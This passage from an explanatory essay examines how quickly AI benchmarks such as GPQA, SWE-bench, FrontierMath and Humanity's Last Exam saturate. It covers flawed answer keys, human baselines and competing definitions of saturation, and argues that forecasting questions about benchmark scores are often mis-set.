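# How fast AI benchmarks saturate, and why forecasting questions about them are set wrong

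## What do saturation, a score threshold and a question's horizon mean?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the best known, a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best system tested in the paper answered 6.9% of them correctly. In August 2021, forecasters in a paid contest predicted that the best score would be 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The best score on that date was 50.3%. Given the forecast, a question asking whether a system would reach 40% by then would have seemed unlikely to resolve yes, but the best score passed that threshold by ten points.

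### Scores, human baselines and ceilings

A score on MATH is the percentage of problems a system answers correctly. The system writes out a solution and boxes its final answer, and a program compares it with the answer key, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. The test set has 5,000 problems, so 6.9% means about 345 correct answers. FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, is scored similarly. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none, and the model may run Python code while it works. The frontier score is the best score any AI system has achieved on a benchmark by a given date, and most forecasting questions about benchmarks are about this score.

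The same system can earn different percentages on the same tasks, depending on the scoring rule. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol four attempts at each question in a corrected set of physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written academic questions. The model averaged 78.7% across the attempts, but scored 91.4% when a question counted as solved if any of the four attempts succeeded. Automatic graders also make mistakes. On another physics benchmark, the grader gave the model zero for writing the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) instead of the equivalent √6P/18 in the answer key.

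To make a score meaningful, benchmark builders often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems each, with one hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. "Human level" on MATH could therefore mean 40%, 90%, or the 100% that the paper estimates an expert could score with enough time.

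Researchers disagree about how to fix this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the AI system. That suits tests of general ability, but it would be a poor baseline for research mathematics, where most such adults would presumably score close to zero. *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark that runs from olympiad to research problems, uses five human teams of different backgrounds. A team of mathematics majors with olympiad experience scored highest, ahead of the team of PhD holders. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on building financial spreadsheets, reports no human baseline, on the ground that the pass rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time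 they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. "Human level" is a poor target for a forecasting question unless the question also specifies the people and the conditions.

A perfect score is often out of reach because some answer keys are wrong and some tasks are broken. The attainable ceiling is the highest score possible given those flaws. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the key is wrong on 8 of them. A system that solves all 100 without having memorised the key scores 92%, because the grader marks 8 of its correct answers as errors. Suppose 4 more tasks are ambiguous, each with two sensible readings, and the key accepts only one. The system will choose the accepted reading about half the time, so it loses about two more points and ends near 90%.

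Flaws on this scale are common. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by hand. Among 300 arithmetic word problems from SVAMP, they corrected 3 answers and removed 27 questions as badly posed. One of the faulty problems begins by stating that there are 14 bags of cookies, then asks how many bags there are. The answer key gave 2. The best models still made fewer errors on SVAMP than it had flawed questions, presumably because a model can often guess what a badly posed question was meant to ask. The share of flawed tasks is therefore only a rough guide to the ceiling, and tends to put it too low.

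Newer and harder benchmarks also contain flawed questions and answer keys. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original 202 questions in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and 78.7% on the 116 they kept. Some of that rise comes from the method, since the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removing the flawed ones was likely to raise its score. Still, they traced most of the failures they reviewed to errors in the questions or answer keys, so a forecaster who treated 100% as the highest achievable score on the original set would have been far too high.

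### Saturation and stagnation

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score near the highest attainable mark and the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both conditions in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which also turns the idea into a statistical index. If the top systems are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, they call it stagnation. The imaginary benchmark with a ceiling of 92% is saturated if its five leading systems all score between 90% and 92%, and stagnant if they all score between 30% and 32%. A saturated benchmark has little room left for higher scores, but scores on a stagnant one can start rising again as soon as someone finds a better method, so a forecaster who mistakes stagnation for saturation will predict a flat line where a jump is possible.

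Reaching the human baseline doesn't mean a benchmark is saturated, because two systems can both beat the people in the sample and still differ by ten points. Saturation also doesn't mean that systems have mastered the task. Benchmarks tend to begin with scores below 50% and level off around 90–95%. Vendrow and colleagues describe how researchers then attribute the remaining errors to noise in the labels and move on, but some of those errors are the models' own mistakes. After the cleaning, most of the models they tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini, still failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds "it" full of ink, because the models took "it" to be the pen.

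A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for measuring models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they built Humanity's Last Exam because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and researchers could learn little from further gains there. Rankings also become unreliable. In word sense disambiguation, the task of picking which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the few percent of labels that are wrong can decide which system comes first when the leaders are within a point of each other (*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, 2026).

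That paper also has a check on whether high scorers had simply memorised the public answer key, including its errors. If they had, correcting the labels should have lowered their scores. On the 211 items whose label changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 and lost 5.

Time to saturation is the number of months from a benchmark's publication to the date it meets a stated definition of saturation. The definition has to be set first, because "above 90%" and "no measurable gap between the top five" can give dates far apart. If no system has saturated a benchmark yet, we know only that its time to saturation is longer than its current age, which statisticians call right-censoring. Leaving such benchmarks out of an average makes benchmarks appear to saturate faster than they do.

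### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question is about a future event and is worded precisely enough for everyone to agree on the outcome afterwards. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), about Humanity's Last Exam, is a well-specified example. It opened for forecasts on 6 February 2026 and has a deadline of 18 December. It names the Center for AI Safety's dashboard as its resolution source and gives the hour at which the organisers will read it. It also includes the high score at the start of February, 38.3%, as a starting point for forecasters.

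The question horizon is the time between opening and deadline, here a little over ten months. Horizons vary widely: Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), about a set of abstract puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, opened in October 2024 and closes in January 2030. (The evaluation group METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI systems, which is a length of task and has nothing to do with this.)

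Many questions also have a threshold, the score that the frontier must reach for the question to resolve "yes". Writers have to choose it before they know much. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts, strongly discourages changes after a question opens in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, because people have already forecast on the old wording. The guidelines also recommend the political scientist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who saw the future perfectly could say whether its criteria had come true. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" fails. "Will any system score at least 80% on FrontierMath by 31 December 2026, according to Epoch AI?" comes close to passing, although a careful writer would add the version of the benchmark and the number of attempts. If events overturn an assumption behind a question,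 Metaculus can annul the question, and nobody receives a score. That happened to the FrontierMath entry in Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026*.

Questions about benchmarks usually come in one of three forms, and FrontierMath has had all of them.

- **Yes/no.** Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved "no". It would have resolved the same way at 20% or at 84%.
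- **Numeric.** Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) has no threshold. Forecasters spread their probability over the possible scores.
- **Date.** Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* fixes the threshold and leaves the date open. In July 2025 this play-money market gave 16% to 2025, 41% to 2026 and 26% to 2027, with most of the rest on later years.

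The three forms are closer than they look. Write S(d) for the frontier score on date d, and T for the date on which the frontier first reaches a threshold θ. The best score so far cannot fall while the tasks and scoring stay the same, so T falls on or before d exactly when S(d) is at least θ, and the two events have the same probability:

P(T ≤ d) = P(S(d) ≥ θ)

The Manifold market thus implied a probability of about 16% for a yes to the question "at least 80% by 31 December 2025?" The numeric question implied a little under 25% in February 2025, when its only fifteen forecasters put a quarter of their probability above 78.5%.

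The threshold of 85% also shows why the ceiling matters. Forecasters on that question considered that perhaps 10% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, which would put the ceiling at 90%, five points above the threshold. Epoch AI later found errors in 42%. Some of those errors may not have made the answer wrong, but if they all did, the ceiling was 58%, and no system could have reached 85% under the original answer key without cheating.

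### How forecasters answer, and who uses the answers

A forecaster answers a yes/no question with a probability and a numeric or date question with a whole probability distribution, which is usually summarised for readers. The median is the value with half the probability on each side; for the numeric FrontierMath question it was 65.7%. The 25th percentile, 52% in that case, has a quarter of the probability below it, and other percentiles are defined the same way. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the probability, so 52% to 78.5% was a 50% credible interval. Platforms also combine individual forecasts, and Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

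Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur, and about 90% of results fall inside their 90% credible intervals. A single miss therefore proves little about calibration, unless the forecaster gave the result a probability near zero. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers choose for their strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

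Scoring rules reward forecasters for giving the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 99% gets −0.01 if right and −4.6 if wrong; one who says 99.9% gets −0.001 if right and −6.9 if wrong.

These forecasts matter to more people than hobbyists. Metaculus runs tournaments with nonprofits and government agencies that want forecasts to inform their decisions. Researchers use benchmark questions in surveys to test overall views of where AI is going. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses one such survey, by AI Digest, about half of which covers scores on benchmarks related to AI research and development. Akhtar and colleagues note that benchmark results guide decisions about deploying models and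 inform regulation, so developers and policymakers also have a stake in the forecasts.

All of them lose something when a question is mis-set, meaning that its threshold or deadline makes the outcome nearly certain, or impossible, soon after the question opens. Information theory measures the loss in bits, and a yes/no question with a fair probability of 50% has one bit of uncertainty to resolve, while one at 99% has about 0.08. Forecasters who all give 99% or more will score within a hundredth of a point of each other if the expected outcome occurs, so the question hardly separates good forecasters from bad ones. An agency that wanted to know how fast systems are improving will learn only that they have passed a mark everyone already knew they would pass. If the deadline is years away, the question may stay open until then with nothing left to forecast.

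## How long did the best-known benchmarks last?

One chart did much to popularize the idea that AI benchmarks wear out faster than they used to. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plotted the best scores on several popular benchmarks over time and compared them with human performance. It reported that AI systems once took decades to pass estimates of human performance but now did so within a few years on newer datasets. Other scientists and publications, including *Science*, adopted the chart. By 2023 its benchmarks looked dated, and Kiela and three other researchers published an update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI.

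### How the chart works

Raw scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the chart puts them all on one scale:

rescaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is a system's score, H is the human baseline, and S is the starting score, which the 2023 update takes from the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 if a system matches the human baseline.

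GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in November 2023, is one example. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives GPT-4's score at the time of release as 39% and the score of experts in the relevant fields as 65%, a gap of 26 points. A system that scores 52% has closed half the gap and appears at −0.5. One that scores 78% is 13 points above the experts and appears at +0.5 (13/26). A perfect score would appear at about +1.35.

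The slope of each line depends on how far below human level the first system started. Suppose people score 90% on two benchmarks, and the best system starts at 80% on one and 10% on the other. A year later, both of its scores have gone up by ten points. The first line rises from −1 to 0, while the second rises only from −1 to −0.875. A steep line can therefore mean either that progress was fast or that the benchmark was nearly beaten when it came out.

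The starting score also depends on what the benchmark's builders happened to try. GPT-4 got 31% when Epoch AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset. If that were the starting score, a later system that scored 78% would appear at +0.38 instead of +0.5.

The date on which a line crosses zero doesn't depend on S, so it is the safer thing to read off the chart. But it does depend on the human baseline, which can vary a lot. For GPQA Diamond, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses an expert score of 81.2%. Against that baseline, our system at 78% is at −0.08 and hasn't reached human level yet.

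### From MNIST to SuperGLUE

*Dynatask* (2022), a paper on software for building benchmarks that researchers keep updating, gives rough estimates of how long the classic benchmarks took to saturate. MNIST (handwritten digits, 1998), Switchboard (telephone speech, 1992) and ImageNet (labelled photographs, 2009) took "several years". SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, 2016), GLUE and SuperGLUE (collections of language-understanding tasks, 2018 and 2019) each took about a year.

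"Several years" is much shorter than the "decades" in the 2021 paper. ImageNet was only twelve years old when that paper appeared, so "decades" can describe at most MNIST and Switchboard. The older benchmarks did last longer, but how much longer depends on which description is correct.

GLUE is the most instructive of the six because it shows that fast saturation isn't new. Its builders judged in 2018 that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", which train a model on general text and then adapt it to a particular task. Kiela and colleagues report that GLUE saturated within a year, before GPT-3 and years before ChatGPT.

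SuperGLUE was supposed to last longer than GLUE. According to Contextual AI's update, it saturated even faster, but that is hard to confirm. In April 2021, Kiela and colleagues wrote only that models already ranked above humans at the top of SuperGLUE's leaderboard. The benchmark dates from 2019, so models could have taken anywhere from a few months to about two years to pass humans.

After SuperGLUE, researchers built much harder benchmarks and began to test models with few or no worked examples instead of training them on thousands. On the updated chart, the lines for this generation are slightly less steep than the ones before, a finding that people who cite the chart tend to leave out. Progress was still quick by the standards of the 1990s. By 2023, HellaSwag, a hard test of common sense, was basically solved, and BIG-Bench Hard was the only benchmark on the chart where systems remained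 relatively far from human level. But going by the chart alone, benchmark lifetimes shrank a lot up to about 2019 and then stopped shrinking.

Kiela and colleagues used the chart to argue that the benchmarks were poor measures of language understanding, not that machines understood language as people do. Systems that scored above 90% on two older datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, scored no higher than 50% on questions people had written to fool them.

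### GPQA: from 39% to about 96%

GPQA's builders wanted questions that a search engine couldn't answer. The full set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing gives 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and over half an hour on average. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the right field scored 65%, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they spotted later.

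Most published scores are for the Diamond subset, 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because the questions were chosen partly for experts' correct answers, experts were bound to score higher on Diamond than on the whole set. This probably explains much of the gap between the 65% expert baseline on the whole set and the 81.2% baseline on Diamond.

Epoch AI ran a long series of models on Diamond under its own conditions, which makes the rise in scores easy to follow. GPT-4 Turbo, released in the same month as the benchmark, scored 42%. Claude 3 Opus reached 47% in February 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 54% in June. At that pace, twelve points in seven months, the benchmark would have lasted more than another two years. Then OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The small version of o1 scored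 62% in September 2024 and the full version 77% in December. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% in March 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in July.

Stanford HAI says AI passed the experts on GPQA in late 2024, about 13 months after the benchmark came out, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. In Epoch AI's runs, the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 82%, and the first model to beat the experts' 81.2% was Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 months after GPQA's release. The three-month difference is about a fifth of the time being measured and could easily decide a forecasting question.

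The best score on GPQA Diamond reached 93% by the end of 2025, leaving little room to measure further improvement. Vals AI, a company that compares models, has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it. Its final leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), has a top score of 95.45% and a fifth-place score of 93.94%, a difference of three questions out of 198. OpenAI's results table of September 2026 has a top score of about 96%. GPQA Diamond now meets both conditions for saturation.

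### SWE-bench: from 2% to 81%, on two sets of tasks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could do the everyday work of a programmer. Its 2,294 tasks were filtered from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code, and must change the code so that previously failing tests pass. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, of which the human programmer had edited about 33 per task.

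In October 2023 the best system, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of them. The models couldn't take in a whole project at once, so a simple search program chose which files they saw. In almost half of the cases, it found none of the files that needed changing. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human had edited, it solved 4.8%. Poor search therefore explains part of the low score, but the model still failed on about 19 tasks out of 20 when it had the right files.

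The high scores that people quote today come from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It contains 500 of the original SWE-bench tasks, checked by human reviewers. By the end of 2025 the best reported score on it was 80.9%, from Claude Opus 4.5. The popular claim that scores rose "from 2% to 81% in two years" compares an early score on the original benchmark with a later score on SWE-bench Verified.

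Choosing a subset of tasks can change scores considerably. Jimenez and colleagues also published SWE-bench Lite, a smaller collection of 300 tasks that are more self-contained. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full benchmark and 2.67% of Lite, so the choice of tasks alone doubled its score. But doubling 2% gives only 4%, so an effect of that size can't explain the rise to 81%. The rise was real, although its exact size in points means little.

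Scores also depend on test conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on the SWE-bench leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, where every model uses the same agent software.

OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing it and 28 months after the release of the original benchmark. After an audit, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. By that estimate, 80.9% was already close to the maximum, and a forecaster waiting for the score to reach 90% would have missed when the benchmark stopped being useful.

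### Checking the Stanford figures

Many people know these histories through Stanford HAI's AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) highlighted one-year gains on three benchmarks introduced in 2023: 18.8 percentage points on MMMU, 48.9 on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. The web version, *Technical Performance* (2025), put them under the heading "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever."

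The 48.9-point gain on GPQA is the difference between o3's 87.7% and GPT-4's score at release, 38.8%. Progress was much slower on MMMU, a less discussed test of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and tables. In February 2026, more than two years after MMMU was introduced, the best model scored 88.2%, still 0.4 points below the best human expert. Yet MMMU was one of three benchmarks from the same year chosen to illustrate how fast AI masters new ones.

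The next edition has a more serious problem. At the end of 2025, AI systems were failing about one in five SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Stanford HAI wrote that performance on the benchmark "rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025." The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeated this as a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Readers would wrongly conclude that AI systems could solve nearly every task.

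These figures are percentages of the human baseline. On the AI Index's scale, 105% means that a model scored 5% higher than people, but it doesn't directly measure the share of tasks solved. According to the report, models were still below the baseline on this benchmark. If "close to 100%" refers to the 80.9% score, the baseline must be slightly higher than that score, perhaps around 83%.

The 2024 figure is harder to make sense of. With a human baseline of 83%, "approximately 60%" of that would be a raw score of about 50%. But the 2025 edition's gain of 67.3 points implies that the best system had solved at least 67.3% of tasks in 2024. If that was 60% of the baseline, the baseline would be 112%, which is impossible. Assuming both editions refer to Verified, they must have used different scores for the same year, perhaps a developer's announcement in one and a public leaderboard in the other.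 Apparent progress during 2025 is about 31 points starting from 50%, but less than 14 starting from 67.3%.

The other one-year gains in the 2026 edition are also large. On OSWorld, which tests whether a system can operate a computer, the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, while computer science students score about 72%. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the best score rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September, against a human baseline of 92%. Neither score had reached the human baseline, so we can't tell from these gains how long the two benchmarks will last.

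### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the ARC puzzles

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5% of them, or two or three problems. Even on the easier tiers, the best score in Epoch AI's own runs that summer was 25%, by GPT-5.

By the end of the year GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% on Tier 4. Stanford HAI commented that the benchmark was designed to stay difficult and correctly noted that the best models still failed on about two problems in three. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, 14 months after its launch.

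The 97.6% score is 42 of the 43 problems in the corrected version. The same 42 answers would have been 84% of the original 50, still a rise of nearly 80 points. Most of the rise to 97.6% came late, with about 26 points in the first five months or so and about 66 in the following nine. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted about 78% in September 2026, and the AI Index's remark, taken as a forecast, would have been much further off.

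Scores also rose faster on the second version of ARC-AGI than on the first. The first version, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, was released in 2019, and scores did not reach 98% until 2026. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires a system to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it eleven months later.

ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, reported that people could solve all the environments and that the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 therefore lasted six months if the higher score counts, though more than a third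 of the scale was still left in the standard set-up.

### Humanity's Last Exam, the slower case

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be the final academic test of its kind, and it has resisted saturation better than the others. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, with a $500,000 prize pool for the best questions. A sample question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

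They also had several leading models try each question before it could go to human reviewers, and rejected the questions the models got right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to review. As the researchers acknowledge, this selection partly explains the low scores at release in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, and o3-mini got 13.4% on the questions without images. Some of those points were luck, since a model may correctly guess the answer to a question it failed during screening. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes in scores near zero would mean little.

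This makes the starting point hard to compare with GPQA's. GPQA was filtered for questions that people from other fields failed to answer, and GPT-4 still got 39%. If GPQA had also excluded every question GPT-4 could answer, its scores would have started close to zero and the same later progress would have looked more dramatic.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that scores would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was 38.3%. *Nature* published their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, on 29 January 2026, a year after the preprint. In that year the best score rose by about 30 points. In September 2026, about 20 months after release, top scores were still around 60–65%.

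That is slow only compared with FrontierMath Tier 4. The score rose by about two and a half points a month in 2025 and about three a month in the first eight or nine months of 2026, so progress hasn't stalled. Some of the remaining points may be impossible to earn, given the faulty questions and answer keys that Ansari and colleagues found in the physics part.

Stanford HAI used Humanity's Last Exam to illustrate its claim that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". This is an odd example, because a benchmark with a top score of 38.3% isn't saturated, however quickly scores rose. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI makes the more careful claim that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years.

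### The lifetimes side by side

The table below lists the dates. The last column gives the months from release to the event in the previous column, or a rough lifetime where there is no exact date. "More than" means the benchmark was still unsaturated at its latest listed score. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline, and when AI passed it | 90% passed, or saturation declared | Months |
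|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | — | — | — | several years |
| MNIST | 1998 | — | — | — | several years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | — | — | — | several years |
| SQuAD | 2016 | — | passed by April 2021 | — | about 12 |
| GLUE | 2018 | — | — | within a year | about 12 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | — | passed by April 2021 | — | about 12, perhaps up to 24 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | — | — | by January 2025 | at most 52 |
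| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 40–90% (six students); lower end passed by June 2022 | — | — |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 1.96% | — | — | — |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 81.2%; late 2024 | by end of 2025 (93%) | about 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | — | not passed by end of 2025 | dropped by OpenAI, February 2026 | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | — | not by September 2026 (60–65%) | more than 20 |
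| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | — | — | not by February 2026 (84.6%) | more than 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | — | September 2026 (97.6%) | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% | September 2026 (99.9%), but 62.7% in the standard set-up | 6, or more than 6 |

Famous benchmarks seem to last roughly as long as they did seven years ago, but the ones that last that long are now much harder. GLUE, which tests the understanding of ordinary English, lasted about 12 months in 2018–19. FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of mathematics problems that can occupy a specialist for days, lasted 14 months in 2025–26. No benchmark in the table clearly lasted less time than GLUE, apart from ARC-AGI-3, whose result depends on the set-up.

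Some modern benchmarks also lasted a long time. MMLU came out in September 2020, and Phan and colleagues reported scores above 90% on it in January 2025. Models may have passed 90% earlier, so MMLU lasted at most 52 months. The original ARC puzzles lasted even longer.

The lifetimes also depend on which event counts as the end. For GPQA Diamond, AI passed the expert baseline after 13 months and 90% by month 25, and Vals AI had retired the benchmark by month 34. Any of these could reasonably count as the end, and the longest lifetime is more than two and a half times the shortest. For older benchmarks such as GLUE, it is often unclear which event is meant, because words like "saturated" appear in paper introductions without a date or definition.

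Finally, a benchmark can become well known partly because it was saturated dramatically. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that a sizable portion of new benchmarks in fields such as language processing quickly trended towards saturation, while scores on others stagnated, in some cases until a sudden burst of progress. We can't tell from fifteen well-known benchmarks how common each pattern is.

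## Is the shortening a general trend, or a result of which benchmarks are counted?

We can't infer how long a typical benchmark lasts from the famous ones, so researchers have also studied benchmarks in bulk. Simon Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Akhtar and colleagues looked more closely at 60 language benchmarks. Both teams found that many benchmarks had stopped producing new records or stopped separating the best systems. Neither team measured whether benchmark lifetimes have shortened, and nobody else seems to have measured this properly.

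### Different definitions give different dates

The oldest popular definition of saturation is that AI has passed human performance, which is how Contextual AI uses the term. Other researchers use a fixed score. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses 90%. The 2026 paper also counts a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period falls to zero. By that definition, a benchmark would be saturated if all five models from a period scored 40%, even though none had reached 90%.

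These events don't happen in a fixed order. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best system on a test of questions about images had scored 84.3%, above the human baseline of about 80% but below 90%. On MMMU, models had passed 80% by early 2026 but still scored slightly below the best human expert.

The choice of definition of saturation can roughly double a benchmark's measured lifetime, as with the 80% and 90% marks on GPQA Diamond. An analyst who used the 90% mark for old benchmarks and the 80% mark for new ones could find that lifetimes had halved even if they had not changed.

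Some people also call a benchmark saturated when its scores stop rising. Stanford HAI gives the example of ImageNet, where the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their prime example of continuous growth, but their data end in mid-2021, so both descriptions are accurate for the years they cover.

Others judge saturation by how quickly scores are rising, whatever their level. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes FrontierMath in a discussion of how short-lived mathematics benchmarks are. By then, 13 months after FrontierMath's release, the best system had solved 40.7% of the problems in the three easier tiers, which none of the definitions above would count as saturation.

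### 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code

Ott and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, a website that was then the largest collection of AI benchmark results. The data covered 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing, with results from 2008 to mid-2021. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. To study how scores develop, they kept only score histories with at least five results over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Some benchmarks use several scoring methods, so these 654 produced 1,079 score histories.

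A self-organising map, a kind of neural network that groups similar shapes, then sorted the curves into three groups.

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Saturation or stagnation (an early rise, then little change) | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues compared results with the best score on record because, with thousands of benchmarks, they couldn't establish the highest attainable score on each. A benchmark whose record had been stuck at 60% for years could therefore end up in the same group as one stuck at 99%, so the 35% is not the share of benchmarks that saturated. They list three possible causes of a flat curve, which can't be told apart from its shape alone: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest.

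Papers with Code is also missing many results. To estimate how many, the researchers chose 20 datasets at random and sampled 365 of the 7,595 papers connected with them. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers among the 7,595. Papers with Code had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

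Gaps like these can distort a curve. If scores on a benchmark rose steadily through ten records, but the fifth to the ninth were missing from the website, the curve would appear to stall and then jump. Some of the 241 "bursts" may therefore be ordinary growth with missing data.

Ott and colleagues conclude that the quick trend towards stagnation or saturation was "especially marked in the recent past". But they sort benchmarks into three groups by the shape of their progress over time, and don't compare lifetimes by year of release. They also report that many language benchmarks produced no new records from 2019 onwards, and that the number of benchmarks with no further results was highest in 2021. They acknowledge that the end of the data probably inflated the 2021 number, because some of those benchmarks may have received new results later.

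### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They added some widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. They kept only text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards, and those from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of them.

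For each benchmark, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. A gap between two scores can be partly luck, because another set of similar questions would have given slightly different results. The index therefore divides the gap by its standard error (SE), a measure of how much it would vary by chance:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

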